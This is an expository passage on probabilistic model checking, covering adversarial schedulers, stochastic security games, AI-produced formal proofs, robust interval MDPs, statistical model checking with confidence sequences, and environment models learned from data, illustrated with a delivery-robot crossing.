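The devices must never both become leader, and they can't, because *elected* is the only state with a leader and it has exactly one. This holds under every scheduler, however bad the network is.

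They should also eventually elect a leader. If the network always delivers, the probability $x$ of success from *toss* satisfies $x = 1/2 + x/2$, so $x = 1$. The chance of having no leader after ten rounds is below one in a thousand. If both coins landed heads with probability 0.3, the results would differ with probability 0.42 in each round, and $x$ would still be 1. Any positive probability of differing is enough, as with the robot's chance of getting a clear view.

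A scheduler that loses every message reduces the probability of success to 0. The modeller can exclude it by adding a fairness condition, here that the network keeps delivering occasionally as long as the devices keep trying. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) gives several methods for computing the worst-case probability that a program terminates under fair scheduling.

If a real network delivered one message and lost the other, A might learn that it leads while B kept waiting. The four-state model leaves this move out, so the proof doesn't cover it.

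Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also analyzed the running time of these checks. Their method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the program if there is no scheduler, and with the square of the size if there is one. The length of the specification matters far more, because with a scheduler the time grows doubly exponentially in that length. They proved that no method can avoid this in general, but point out that programs tend to be large and specifications short, which makes this growth less of a problem.

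Later researchers applied model checkers to algorithms for consensus, leader election and self-stabilisation, in which a network recovers by itself from any starting state. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting states of a self-stabilising algorithm by Herman lead to the longest expected recovery time, and results from a model checker supported the conjecture. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, proving it took more than another ten years. A model checker can confirm such a claim for particular network sizes, but the conjecture covered all sizes.

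### Schedulers that see too much

Fairness does not guarantee that the election succeeds. The scheduler may use the entire history, including coin tosses that the devices have not yet revealed. It can deliver the messages whenever the two results agree and lose them whenever they differ. The network is still fair, because messages get through in about half of all rounds, but the devices never elect a leader, so the worst-case probability of success is 0.

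An ordinary network loses messages regardless of their contents. If the scheduler must decide whether to deliver each round without knowing that round's coin flips, every delivered round succeeds with probability 1/2, and the worst-case probability of eventual success rises from 0 to 1. Encrypting the messages would help justify this restriction even against an attacker who controls the network.

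Over a short horizon the difference is smaller. Suppose the network can lose the messages of at most one of the first two rounds. A scheduler that sees the coins can reduce the chance of an election within two rounds to 1/4, while one that can't see them can reduce it only to 1/2. If the first results differ, the scheduler that sees the coins loses those messages, and the second round then succeeds half the time. If the first results agree, it loses the second round's messages instead, so there is no election in either round.

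Telephone networks have the same problem, as de Alfaro showed in *The Verification of Probabilistic Systems Under Memoryless Partial-Information Policies is Hard* (1999). In his example, the number of free lines follows known statistics, but nobody knows when a particular user will call, so the model leaves the timing open. The worst scheduler places calls only when every line is busy, so the guaranteed share of successful calls is 0, however many lines are free on average. A fairness condition barely changes this, since the scheduler can place a tiny fraction of the calls at better times and still bring the share arbitrarily close to 0.

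Giving the scheduler too much information makes the analysis conservative. The scheduler can do everything that a less informed one can, so any bound on harm that holds for it also holds for the real system. But if the bound is too high, the cause may be a coincidence that could not happen in a real network.

The obvious repair is to require the scheduler to choose the same way in any two histories that it can't tell apart, but this makes the computation much harder. With full information, an algorithm can decide in time polynomial in the size of the model whether some scheduler can, with positive probability, keep the system inside a given set of states forever. With partial information, this question is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method needs exponential time on some models. De Alfaro proved that the question is still NP-complete if the scheduler has no memory, so all known methods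 for that case also take exponential time in the worst case. Checking PCTL requirements becomes at least as hard.

Deciding whether the probability of reaching a target can exceed a given threshold is harder still. A scheduler that observes nothing has to fix all its moves in advance, like the input tape of one of Rabin's probabilistic automata. No algorithm can decide, for every model, whether some tape exceeds the threshold. If the number of steps is limited, a computer can in principle try all the tapes. It therefore makes sense to compute the full-information bound first, and to restrict what the scheduler observes only if that bound is too high.

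### An opponent and chance together

In computer security, a well-informed scheduler can be a realistic model of an attacker, and the worst-case scheduler is useful in itself because it describes a plan of attack. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an early study of a software interface that handles PINs. The study modelled the attacker's possible requests as nondeterministic choices in an MDP and used a model checker to compute the best sequence of requests for working out a PIN.

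This method works when the defender follows a fixed program. If the defender has choices too, an MDP can't represent the contest, because a single maximum over all the choices would have the defender helping the attacker. A stochastic game says which player makes each choice. In the turn-based version, the players move in different states, and chance settles the outcome of each move. Let $x_s$ be the probability of a successful attack from state $s$ when both sides play as well as they can. It is 1 where the attack has succeeded and 0 where it no longer can. Elsewhere,

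$$x_s = \begin{cases} \min_{a} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot x_{s'} & \text{if the defender moves in } s\\ \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot x_{s'} & \text{if the attacker moves in } s.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a company has two servers and enough staff to watch one at a time. An attack succeeds with probability 0.1 on the watched server and 0.9 on the other. If the attacker can see which server the staff are watching, the attacker can always choose the other one and succeed with probability 0.9. If both sides choose at the same moment, the game is concurrent, and the company can toss a coin to decide which server to watch. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, whichever server the attacker picks. No defence can guarantee a lower probability, because the attacker can also choose by coin toss and succeed with probability 0.5.

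The company still needs evidence for the figures of 0.1 and 0.9 and a full list of the attacker's moves, but it doesn't need evidence about the attacker's habits. Researchers have built games for threat analysis from technical knowledge bases, and these games leave out any technique missing from the knowledge base.

The server game is zero-sum because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also cover games in which each player has a separate objective. For these, the software searches for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee because it depends on the opponent's objective having been guessed correctly and on the opponent pursuing it competently. A zero-sum bound holds even if the opponent has other aims or is confused.

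### Proofs about the program alone

A proof about a deterministic program needs no probabilities if the requirement concerns only what the program's code does. The environment supplies the inputs, and the proof covers every possible input. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale of the work.

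The proofs concern 239 entry points for fuzzing, which means testing a program on many generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. The core of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read 180 million lines.

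Somebody has to read the theorems and the model of the machine. The model contains a single-threaded program with all its library code built in, a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a version of Linux that behaves as specified. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard library.

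Leip's team proved a theorem about a complete run of a program on x86. The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main code begins.

A more detailed model allows the proof to cover some of these assumptions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. In their hardware model, the steps of eight cores, the disk, other devices and interrupts can interleave in any order, and the power can fail at any moment. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing RISC-V specification on which the proof relied. A model of the environment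 can thus have bugs too, and a proof checker won't necessarily reveal them. The theorem covers only safety. It rules out wrong output, but a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system to check that it prints something.

The part that people have to trust can be much smaller than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified key security properties of the reference code for Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. A reviewer of those 26,000 lines has about 1/250 as much to read, but an error in them could undermine the whole result.

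A similar proof for the delivery robot could show that, for every possible sequence of inputs, the controller never issues "go" while its input is "blocked". The operator could then rule out a software fault that sends the robot out when its view is blocked. The risk of 0.01 with a clear view would stay the same, because it depends on how carts move.

### False alarms and monitored assumptions

Once the model includes carts that may do anything, the worst-case collision probability at the crossing is 1. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) raise this problem as a general objection to nondeterministic environment models in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that such models have worked well for device drivers and for cache coherence protocols, which keep the copies of data in a computer's memory consistent. In those cases the interface between the system and its surroundings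 is well defined. A self-driving car in rush-hour traffic has no such interface, and it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

Even with a complete list, they argue, an overly broad model would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful. If the model allows any parked car to jump sideways into the lane, every car that drives past one counts as unsafe. The engineers can't fix this by improving the car, and they may overlook a real fault among the spurious reports.

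Their remedy is for engineers to find assumptions $A$ about the environment that are enough to guarantee that a system $S$ meets a requirement $\Phi$, and that $S$ can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally $A$ is as weak as possible, but a slightly stronger assumption may be easier to check. In their example, a car that has to keep a minimum distance from every object might track the traffic lights, the speeds of nearby vehicles and whether humans are driving them. If there is a human operator, $A$ should also be simple enough for the car to explain why it may no longer be able to keep its distance.

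Suppose the robot needs four seconds to get over the crossing. If no cart is within 12 metres when it sets off, and none goes faster than 3 metres per second, then no cart can reach it in time. The carts can brake, swerve or turn round as they like within those limits, and the worst-case collision probability is 0 instead of 1.

Before it leaves, the robot can check the assumption about distances but not the one about speed, which covers the next four seconds. It can't detect a speed violation until it happens. A cart 13 metres away that suddenly speeds up to 6 metres per second arrives in just over two seconds, when the robot is about halfway across. The alarm would be correct but probably too late. Requiring 24 clear metres would make the robot safe at cart speeds of up to 6 metres per second, but it would have to wait longer when the crossing is busy. Seshia and colleagues had managed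 to extract monitorable assumptions only in simple cases, and they called for more research.

Monitored assumptions also bring statistics back in. If no collision can happen while $A$ holds, then

$$\Pr(F\ crash) \leq \Pr(A \text{ fails at some point}).$$

An operator who wants a number for the right-hand side has to find out how often carts break the speed limit. Seshia and colleagues also want engineers to gather data about the environment and learn models from that data. They add that the model must represent the uncertainty in the learned probabilities, which a single figure for each event can't do.

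## Bounding the probabilities, and what data can support

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two crossings. At the old one, robots with a clear view have set off 1,000 times and collided ten times. At the new one, they have set off 50 times without a collision. If a model uses the observed collision rates as its probabilities, the risk is 0.01 at the old crossing and 0 at the new one, so every robot should take the new one. Yet if the true risk at the new crossing were 0.05, there would be about a one in thirteen chance of seeing no collisions in 50 crossings. A standard statistical calculation gives a risk between 0.005 and 0.018 for the old crossing, and between 0 and 0.071 for the new one. A designer who wants the smaller worst-case risk should therefore use the old crossing.

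Even someone who knew the exact risk of a collision couldn't say whether the next crossing will end in one. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data don't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the risk itself, and it shrinks as the counts grow. A single probability expresses only the randomness, and allowing a scheduler to do anything makes no use of the data from the 1,000 crossings. The best argument for using a range of probabilities is that it still treats the collision as random, while its width shows how much the data leave open about the risk.

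Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a range sometimes reflects real variation in the probability, rather than ignorance that data could remove. The risk may differ between a dry morning and an icy evening, for example. More crossings would then give a better estimate of the average, but the operator would still need the range to cover the icy evenings.

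### Finding the worst distribution

A robust MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary one, but each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible distributions over the next state instead of one. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks a distribution from the set, and the next state is drawn from it. In an interval MDP, the set contains every distribution whose probabilities lie within given lower and upper limits.

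If the agent wants to keep the probability of harm low, the equation for the risk $x_s$ gains a second optimisation:

$$x_s = \min_{a}\ \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\cdot x_{s'}.$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. The states with fixed values of 1 and 0 are the same as in an ordinary MDP, and value iteration works as before, except that each round must find the worst allowed transition probabilities for every state and action.

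For an interval MDP, that choice takes one pass through a sorted list. Suppose "go" with a clear view can also leave the robot stalled on the track, where a cart later hits it with probability 0.2.

| Next state | Risk from there | Allowed probability | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *crash* | 1 | 0.005 to 0.03 | 0.03 |
| *stalled* | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.07 |
| *across* | 0 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.90 |

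The algorithm first gives every next state its lower limit. These add up to 0.925, which leaves 0.075 to distribute. It starts with the riskiest state, *crash*, which receives 0.025 and reaches its upper limit. *Stalled* could take another 0.08, but only 0.05 is left, so it ends at 0.07. *Across* stays at its lower limit. The worst-case risk is 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.044.

Using the upper limits for both *crash* and *stalled* would give a risk of 0.05, but then the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.03. Assigning the 0.075 in the opposite order gives the best case, a risk of 0.01. Since the risks of the next states change during value iteration, the algorithm sorts the states again in every round.

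An $L_1$-MDP describes the set with a single margin $d$ around an estimated distribution, rather than a range for each probability. It allows any distribution whose probabilities differ from the estimate by at most $d$ in total, so nature can move up to $d/2$ of probability from the safest outcomes to the riskiest one. If the estimates are 0.01 for *crash*, 0.04 for *stalled* and 0.95 for *across*, a margin of 0.04 lets nature move 0.02 from *across* to *crash*, which raises the risk from 0.018 to 0.038.

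Both kinds of set are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of any two of their distributions. Robust MDPs with convex sets are sometimes called convex MDPs. Convexity usually makes nature's worst choice easy to compute. According to Suilen and colleagues, PRISM and Storm both support basic checks of interval MDPs.

### Ranges that depend on each other

The equation lets nature choose separately for each state and action. This is only correct if the set is rectangular, which means that a choice in one place doesn't restrict the choices elsewhere:

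$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

Real uncertainties often break this condition. Suppose the robot has to cross one track and then another, and every cart uses one or the other. If a share $x$ of the carts uses the first track, the risk is $0.02x$ there and $0.02(1-x)$ on the second, so the total risk is at most 0.02, whatever $x$ is. A rectangular model ignores this connection and allows all the carts to be on the first track while the robot crosses it, and then all of them to be on the second. The worst-case risk it gives is $1 - 0.98^2 = 0.0396$, almost twice as high.

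The higher figure is still a valid upper bound, and it would be the right one if the carts could change tracks in the meantime. Keeping the connection takes more computing time. Suilen and colleagues report from earlier work that, for objectives that give less weight to later rewards, evaluating a policy with convex sets takes polynomial time if the choices are independent between states, but is NP-hard in general if they are not. The easier bound should therefore be computed first, as with schedulers that have access to too much information.

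When one unknown number affects two actions in the same state, the expected reward the agent can guarantee also depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the number. In a small example by Suilen and colleagues, the agent can guarantee 75 if nature doesn't see the action, but only 55 if it does. The software's user has to decide which version fits. The first fits a cart's braking distance, which doesn't depend on what the robot has just decided, while the second fits a driver who is watching the robot and may respond to it.

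### Choosing once or at every visit

The unknown probabilities may stay fixed, as when every cart has the same unknown braking distance, or they may change within their bounds at each visit to a state, as when different drivers come past. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that both versions give the same worst-case value if the sets are rectangular and the policies are memoryless. Over an unlimited horizon, the risks of the next states are the same at every visit, so the probabilities that are worst at the first visit are also worst at later ones.

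The versions can differ when there is a deadline, because the worst choice may depend on how many steps remain. They can also differ if the agent can't observe the whole state.

The difference is large when the agent could learn which model it is in. Suppose drivers give way to robots at some sites but never at others. A multi-environment MDP represents this as a finite list of complete models, one of which is chosen at the start. A robot that watches a few carts go by can work out which kind of site it is at and act on that. A rectangular model would let the drivers behave one way while the robot watches and another way when it crosses, so watching would have no value. The multi-environment MDP is the better model here, but it requires a more complicated policy, which may need memory and random choices.

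Sometimes there is also evidence about which models are likely. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone whose risk depends on the weather. Historical records give a distribution over weather conditions, so the operator can estimate the probability that the drone can fly safely on a random day, instead of planning every flight for the worst storm in the range. That probability depends on whether the drone can check the weather before choosing its policy. A guarantee that covers 99 per cent of days is weaker than one that covers all of them, and the worst days may come one after another.

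### From counts to ranges

The ranges for the two crossings came from the Clopper–Pearson method, often called the exact binomial method. Suppose there were $k$ collisions in $n$ crossings, and the analyst accepts a probability $\delta$ that the range misses the true risk. The upper limit is the risk at which $k$ or fewer collisions would happen with probability $\delta/2$, and the lower limit is the risk at which $k$ or more would happen with that same probability. For ten collisions in 1,000 crossings and $\delta = 0.05$, the range is about 0.005 to 0.018.

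Hoeffding's inequality is simpler. It gives the range

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is 0.01 ± 0.043 here, or 0 to 0.053 after cutting off the negative part. The margin is the same whether the event is rare or common, which makes the method wasteful for accidents. With the same share of collisions, it would need more than 25,000 crossings to bring the upper limit down to 0.018.

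Model checkers that work from data have nevertheless mostly used Hoeffding's inequality. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compared it with Clopper–Pearson and a corrected form of the Wilson score interval. Both needed fewer samples, and Clopper–Pearson gave the narrower ranges of the two for probabilities near 0 or 1. The paper also used the model's structure to avoid estimating probabilities that can't affect the answer, such as the chance that looking succeeds at the crossing. Together, these changes cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

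If there have been no collisions, the lower limit is 0 and the analyst can use all of $\delta$ for the upper limit $p$, which solves $(1-p)^n = \delta$. For 3,000 crossings and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is about 0.001. For this $\delta$, $p$ is about $3/n$, so a bound of $10^{-7}$ would require about 30 million crossings without a collision.

All these calculations assume that the crossings are independent and have the same risk. If one robot made all 3,000 crossings at one site in dry weather, they provide little evidence about the risk for other robots, at other sites or in rain.

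A guarantee based on data contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In "the risk is at most 0.018, with 95 per cent confidence", 0.018 is the limit on the risk, and 95 per cent means that the method produces a range containing the true risk at least 95 per cent of the times it is used. It doesn't mean that 95 per cent of robots will be safe. When the range misses the true risk, that risk may be above the limit, and nobody can tell this from the limit alone.

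A model usually has many unknown probabilities, and all their ranges should be right at once. The simplest way to keep the chance of any error to at most $\delta$ is to divide $\delta$ among them, because the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. With three unknown probabilities at the crossing, each gets 0.0167, and the upper limit for ten collisions in 1,000 crossings rises from 0.018 to about 0.020. With a thousand unknown probabilities, it would rise only to about 0.03. The main difficulty with a large model is that every state and action needs its own observations.

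### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses such counts to draw conclusions about the whole system. For an MDP with unknown probabilities, the software usually runs the system, counts what happens after each action, builds an interval MDP from the counts, and solves it for a lower and an upper bound on the probability in question. If the bounds are too far apart, it collects more data and repeats the calculation.

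The result is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means the answer is within some $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and "probably" means this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For a long time, such guarantees were impractical for properties without a time limit. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives an example in which an action leads to a goal or a dead end, each with probability 0.5. An earlier method would need more than a billion steps before it could improve its first estimate, while the paper's method can start after five. If four of the five samples end in the dead end, Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.1 shows that the dead end has a probability of at least 0.32, so the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the bounds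 on that probability are roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The method must also account for outcomes it hasn't seen yet. It adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of the outcomes it has seen, and for the upper bound it assumes that all the remaining probability leads to the goal. If the "goal" is a collision, the upper bound counts all of that remaining probability as leading to a collision.

The bounds are much tighter when the software is given the number of possible outcomes of each action. Ashok and colleagues ran their software for 30 minutes on each of 16 models. With this information, the final bounds were less than 0.1 apart on every model. With only a lower limit on the smallest probability in the model, they were that close on six models, and on five they did not narrow at all. For a model of a wireless network, the gap between the bounds was 0 with the extra information and 0.87 without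 it.

### Looking at the data more than once

The three-step procedure can become unreliable if the operator uses the results to decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose the operator of the crossing computes a 95 per cent range after every 100 crossings and opens the service as soon as the upper limit falls below 0.02. Each range alone has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the true risk, but repeated checking gives the operator more chances to stop after a lucky run of crossings. The final range can therefore miss the true risk more than 5 per cent of the time.

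Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in six earlier methods and concluded that their proofs of correctness are invalid. They also proved that, for the usual kinds of range and a small enough $\delta$, there are true probabilities that will, with certainty, fall outside the range at some point if sampling goes on forever. The problem seems to be less serious in practice. They couldn't find a case in which existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because those programs' ranges are so wide.

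The 2019 method avoids the mistake by giving each look at the data half the error allowance of the previous one, so the total never exceeds $\delta$. Its proof is sound in this respect, but Kueffner and colleagues found that the program divided the allowance incorrectly. The halving is also wasteful, because it doesn't account for each look using mostly the same data as the one before.

A confidence sequence is a series of ranges $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that are all correct together with high probability:

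$$\Pr(\text{for every } t,\ p \in C_t) \geq 1-\delta.$$

An ordinary method guarantees only that $\Pr(p \in C_t) \geq 1-\delta$ for each fixed $t$. With a confidence sequence, the operator may check $C_t$ after every crossing and stop at any time for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each possible value $q$ of the risk. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each crossing, the gambler predicts a collision with some probability $u$, based on the crossings so far. If a collision happens, the money is multiplied by $u/q$, and if not, by $(1-u)/(1-q)$. When $q$ is the true risk, the expected factor is

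$$q\cdot\frac{u}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-u}{1-q} = 1,$$

so the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality states that in such a game, the probability of ever reaching $1/\delta$ units is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the analyst can therefore rule out any $q$ against which the gambler has turned 1 unit into more than 20. The values that remain form the range.

If a gambler starts out treating all risks as equally likely, ten collisions in 1,000 crossings give a range of about 0.002 to 0.028 for the collision probability. The exact method gave 0.005 to 0.018, but that range is valid only if the operator decided in advance to look once, after exactly 1,000 crossings. The gambler's range is wider because it allows the operator to look at any time.

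Kueffner and colleagues extended this idea from single probabilities to whole distributions. Their best method, ValueTest, directly bounds the weighted average in the Bellman equation, so it doesn't need to divide $\delta$ among the possible outcomes of an action. In tests on single distributions, it was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals valid at only one moment.

They then compared 20 methods on standard MDP benchmarks, repeated each experiment ten times, and counted how many samples each method needed relative to the best one for that model. ValueTest scored 1.3 on average, and the 2019 method, which they had reimplemented with corrections, scored 50. Part of this gap comes from the older method's other weaknesses. The best version of the three-step procedure with a properly divided error allowance scored 5.9. ValueTest ran out of time on one model and scored 1.1 without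 it. Each run was limited to two minutes and the models were moderate in size, so the experiments don't show how the methods compare on very large ones.

### How errors add up over many steps

A small error in each step can become a large one over a long run. Suppose the model and the real system are Markov chains with the same states, and that the model has transition probabilities $Q$ and the real system has $P$. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that, from every state, the distance between the next-state distributions under $P$ and $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

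Let $x^n_s$ be the real probability of reaching harm from $s$ within $n$ steps, and $y^n_s$ the probability in the model. With no steps left, the two are equal, because the system is either in a harmful state or not. For a state that is not harmful, the difference after $n$ steps splits into two parts:

$$x^n_s - y^n_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,(x^{n-1}_{s'} - y^{n-1}_{s'}) + \sum_{s'} \big(P(s,s') - Q(s,s')\big)\,y^{n-1}_{s'}.$$

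The first part is an average of the errors over the remaining $n-1$ steps, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The second part is the effect of using the wrong distribution in the present step. Moving an amount $\varepsilon$ of probability between outcomes whose risks all lie between 0 and 1 can change the average risk by at most $\varepsilon$. Each step therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error, and

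$$|x^n_s - y^n_s| \leq n\varepsilon.$$

The same bound holds for an MDP, because it holds for each policy separately, and so also for the best and the worst policy.

The bound is nearly exact in some cases. If the model includes no risk of failure but the real system fails with probability 0.001 in each step, the error after 100 steps is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 0.095, and the bound is 0.1. Keeping the error below 0.001 over 1,000 steps would require a model accurate to within $10^{-6}$ in every state. Showing that even one unseen event is that rare takes about three million observations of the relevant state and action. The bound gives no guarantee over an unlimited horizon, which is correct, since a risk of one in a billion per step makes harm certain if the system runs forever.

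In other cases, the bound is far too pessimistic. The robot that looks until it can see takes only one risky step, however long it waits, so an error of 0.008 in the clear-view risk changes the total by only 0.008. Solving the interval MDP takes this into account. The $n\varepsilon$ bound is more useful at the planning stage, as a rough guide to how much data a long task will need.

### What the counts can't show

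Both methods need the list of possible outcomes to be complete. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, then the chance of never seeing a particular outcome in $n$ trials is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, about 3,000 trials bring this bound below 5 per cent. But $p_{\min}$ is an assumption about the environment, and the trials can't confirm it.

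Without such an assumption or a list of possible outcomes, no finite amount of data can give a general guarantee for an unlimited horizon. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin tossed until it lands heads. The probability that it eventually does is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none, and a million tails in a row don't settle which is the case. An operator who wants a meaningful safety bound from data alone should therefore ask about a limited number of crossings.

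Rates can also drift. Last year's 1,000 crossings describe last year's carts. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 paper, uses a method that doesn't need the rates to stay constant, known as linearly updating intervals. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives the formula. The range starts with limits $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ and a strength $m$, which says how many observations the starting range is worth. After $N$ more trials with $k$ events, the new limits are

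$$\frac{m\,\underline{p} + k}{m+N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m\,\overline{p} + k}{m+N},$$

and the strength becomes $m+N$.

Suppose the operator starts with a range of 0.001 to 0.05 and a strength of 100. Ten collisions in 1,000 crossings narrow the range to 0.009 to 0.014. This is tighter than the exact method's range but lacks its guarantee. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that the method rules out PAC guarantees. The 2024 paper states that the learned model need not contain the true one, although the method has held up in experiments.

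Now suppose new drivers arrive and the risk jumps to 0.05. After 100 more crossings with five collisions, the range rises to 0.013–0.017. The true risk is still about three times the upper limit, because most of the data come from the 1,000 old crossings. Giving old data less weight would make the range react faster, but it would also make the range wider. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shows that the ranges converge to the true probabilities if these stay constant. If they keep changing, there is no fixed value to converge to. Confidence sequences have the same problem, and Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

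The robot's own policy can change the risk when people adapt to it, as when drivers stop slowing down for a robot that always waits. A range of probabilities covers drivers who adapt within its limits, since the analysis allows for the worst value in the range at every visit. But the operator has no reason to think that limits estimated under the old policy will hold under the new one. The operator can try the new policy under supervision and count again, but this takes time and exposes people to the risk during the trial.

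### Models learned from simulators and from people

So far, a human modeller has chosen the states, and the data have supplied only the probabilities. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, CASTLE, that learns the states from data as well. It starts from recorded runs of an agent in a simulator, where each situation is a list of real numbers such as a position and a speed. It reduces these lists to the features that matter most for choosing an action, and groups similar situations into clusters. An automata-learning algorithm then builds a finite MDP by arranging the runs in a tree and merging two branches if a statistical test finds no difference between what happens after them.

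A model checker computes the policy with the highest probability of success in this MDP. The agent tries the policy in the simulator, and CASTLE uses the new runs to improve the model. Policies computed from the learned models solved four standard control problems. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, they did as well as or better than policies from deep reinforcement learning.

Success at the task is weak evidence about rare dangers, though. If two situations differ only in that one leads to a crash once in 10,000 times, a test on a few hundred runs will usually find no difference, and the learning algorithm will merge them. The merged model can still produce a policy that performs very well on average. A safety claim would need a bound on the error from merging and a simulator that matches the real machine. The same caution applies to shields built on learned models, and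 to ProbGuard, a monitor for language-model agents that learns a Markov chain from their recorded behaviour.

People are harder to model than spacecraft because no simulator can generate their behaviour from physical laws. Junges, Jansen and colleagues, in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, start from experiments in which people walked along a path in virtual reality, picking up some objects and avoiding others. A learning algorithm had turned these data into a score $q_i$ for each movement $i$ a person could make in a given situation. Junges and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

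$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how consistently people choose the movement with the highest score. Suppose left, straight on and right have scores of 1, 2 and 0. The person leaves the straight path with probability 0.33 if $\tau = 1$, and about 0.00005 if $\tau = 0.1$. A robot that passes close by would look dangerous in the first model and safe in the second, so an analyst should check that the chosen temperature fits the data before relying on the result.

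For situations that never came up in the experiments, Junges and colleagues let the worst-case scheduler choose the person's behaviour. They do the same when the scores conflict, for example when two obstacles are equally near and suggest different movements. Adding a robot turns the model into a stochastic game, in which the robot makes its own choices and an opponent makes those the data didn't determine. The software then looks for a policy that keeps the robot safe whatever the opponent chooses.

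Using probabilities where there are data and the worst case where there are none is a sensible way to combine the approaches. It also shows where to collect more data. The gaps don't matter if the best and worst ways of filling them give nearly the same risk. If the risks are very different, the worst-case strategy shows which situations are responsible. The model still uses a single probability for each movement in the situations the experiments covered, even where only a few people contributed data. Replacing those probabilities with ranges would make the guarantee better reflect the uncertainty in the data, but would also raise the calculated worst-case risk.

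### Agents that revise their own models

A fixed model eventually goes out of date in an environment that keeps changing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents update and verify their models as they work. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a formal requirement and a program in PRISM's modelling language that describes the new surroundings. A model checker would check the program against the requirement and report any counterexamples. The language model would then revise the program, and the agent would use the revised program to plan, act and collect more data before repeating the process.

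Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. If someone blocks a corridor, the language model rewrites the program and the robot plans a new route. If traffic patterns shift and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject risky changes to the policy. A more difficult case arises when the robot, which has trained mostly in the main corridor, discovers a shortcut that looks faster. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never been there when forklifts were using it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data.

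The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that existing estimates of model error are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored set of states. Neither assumption holds for a robot that keeps changing its policy. Delgrange suggests building on safe policy improvement, a method that accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one in every model compatible with the data. So far, that method needs a lot of data and works mainly on small problems.

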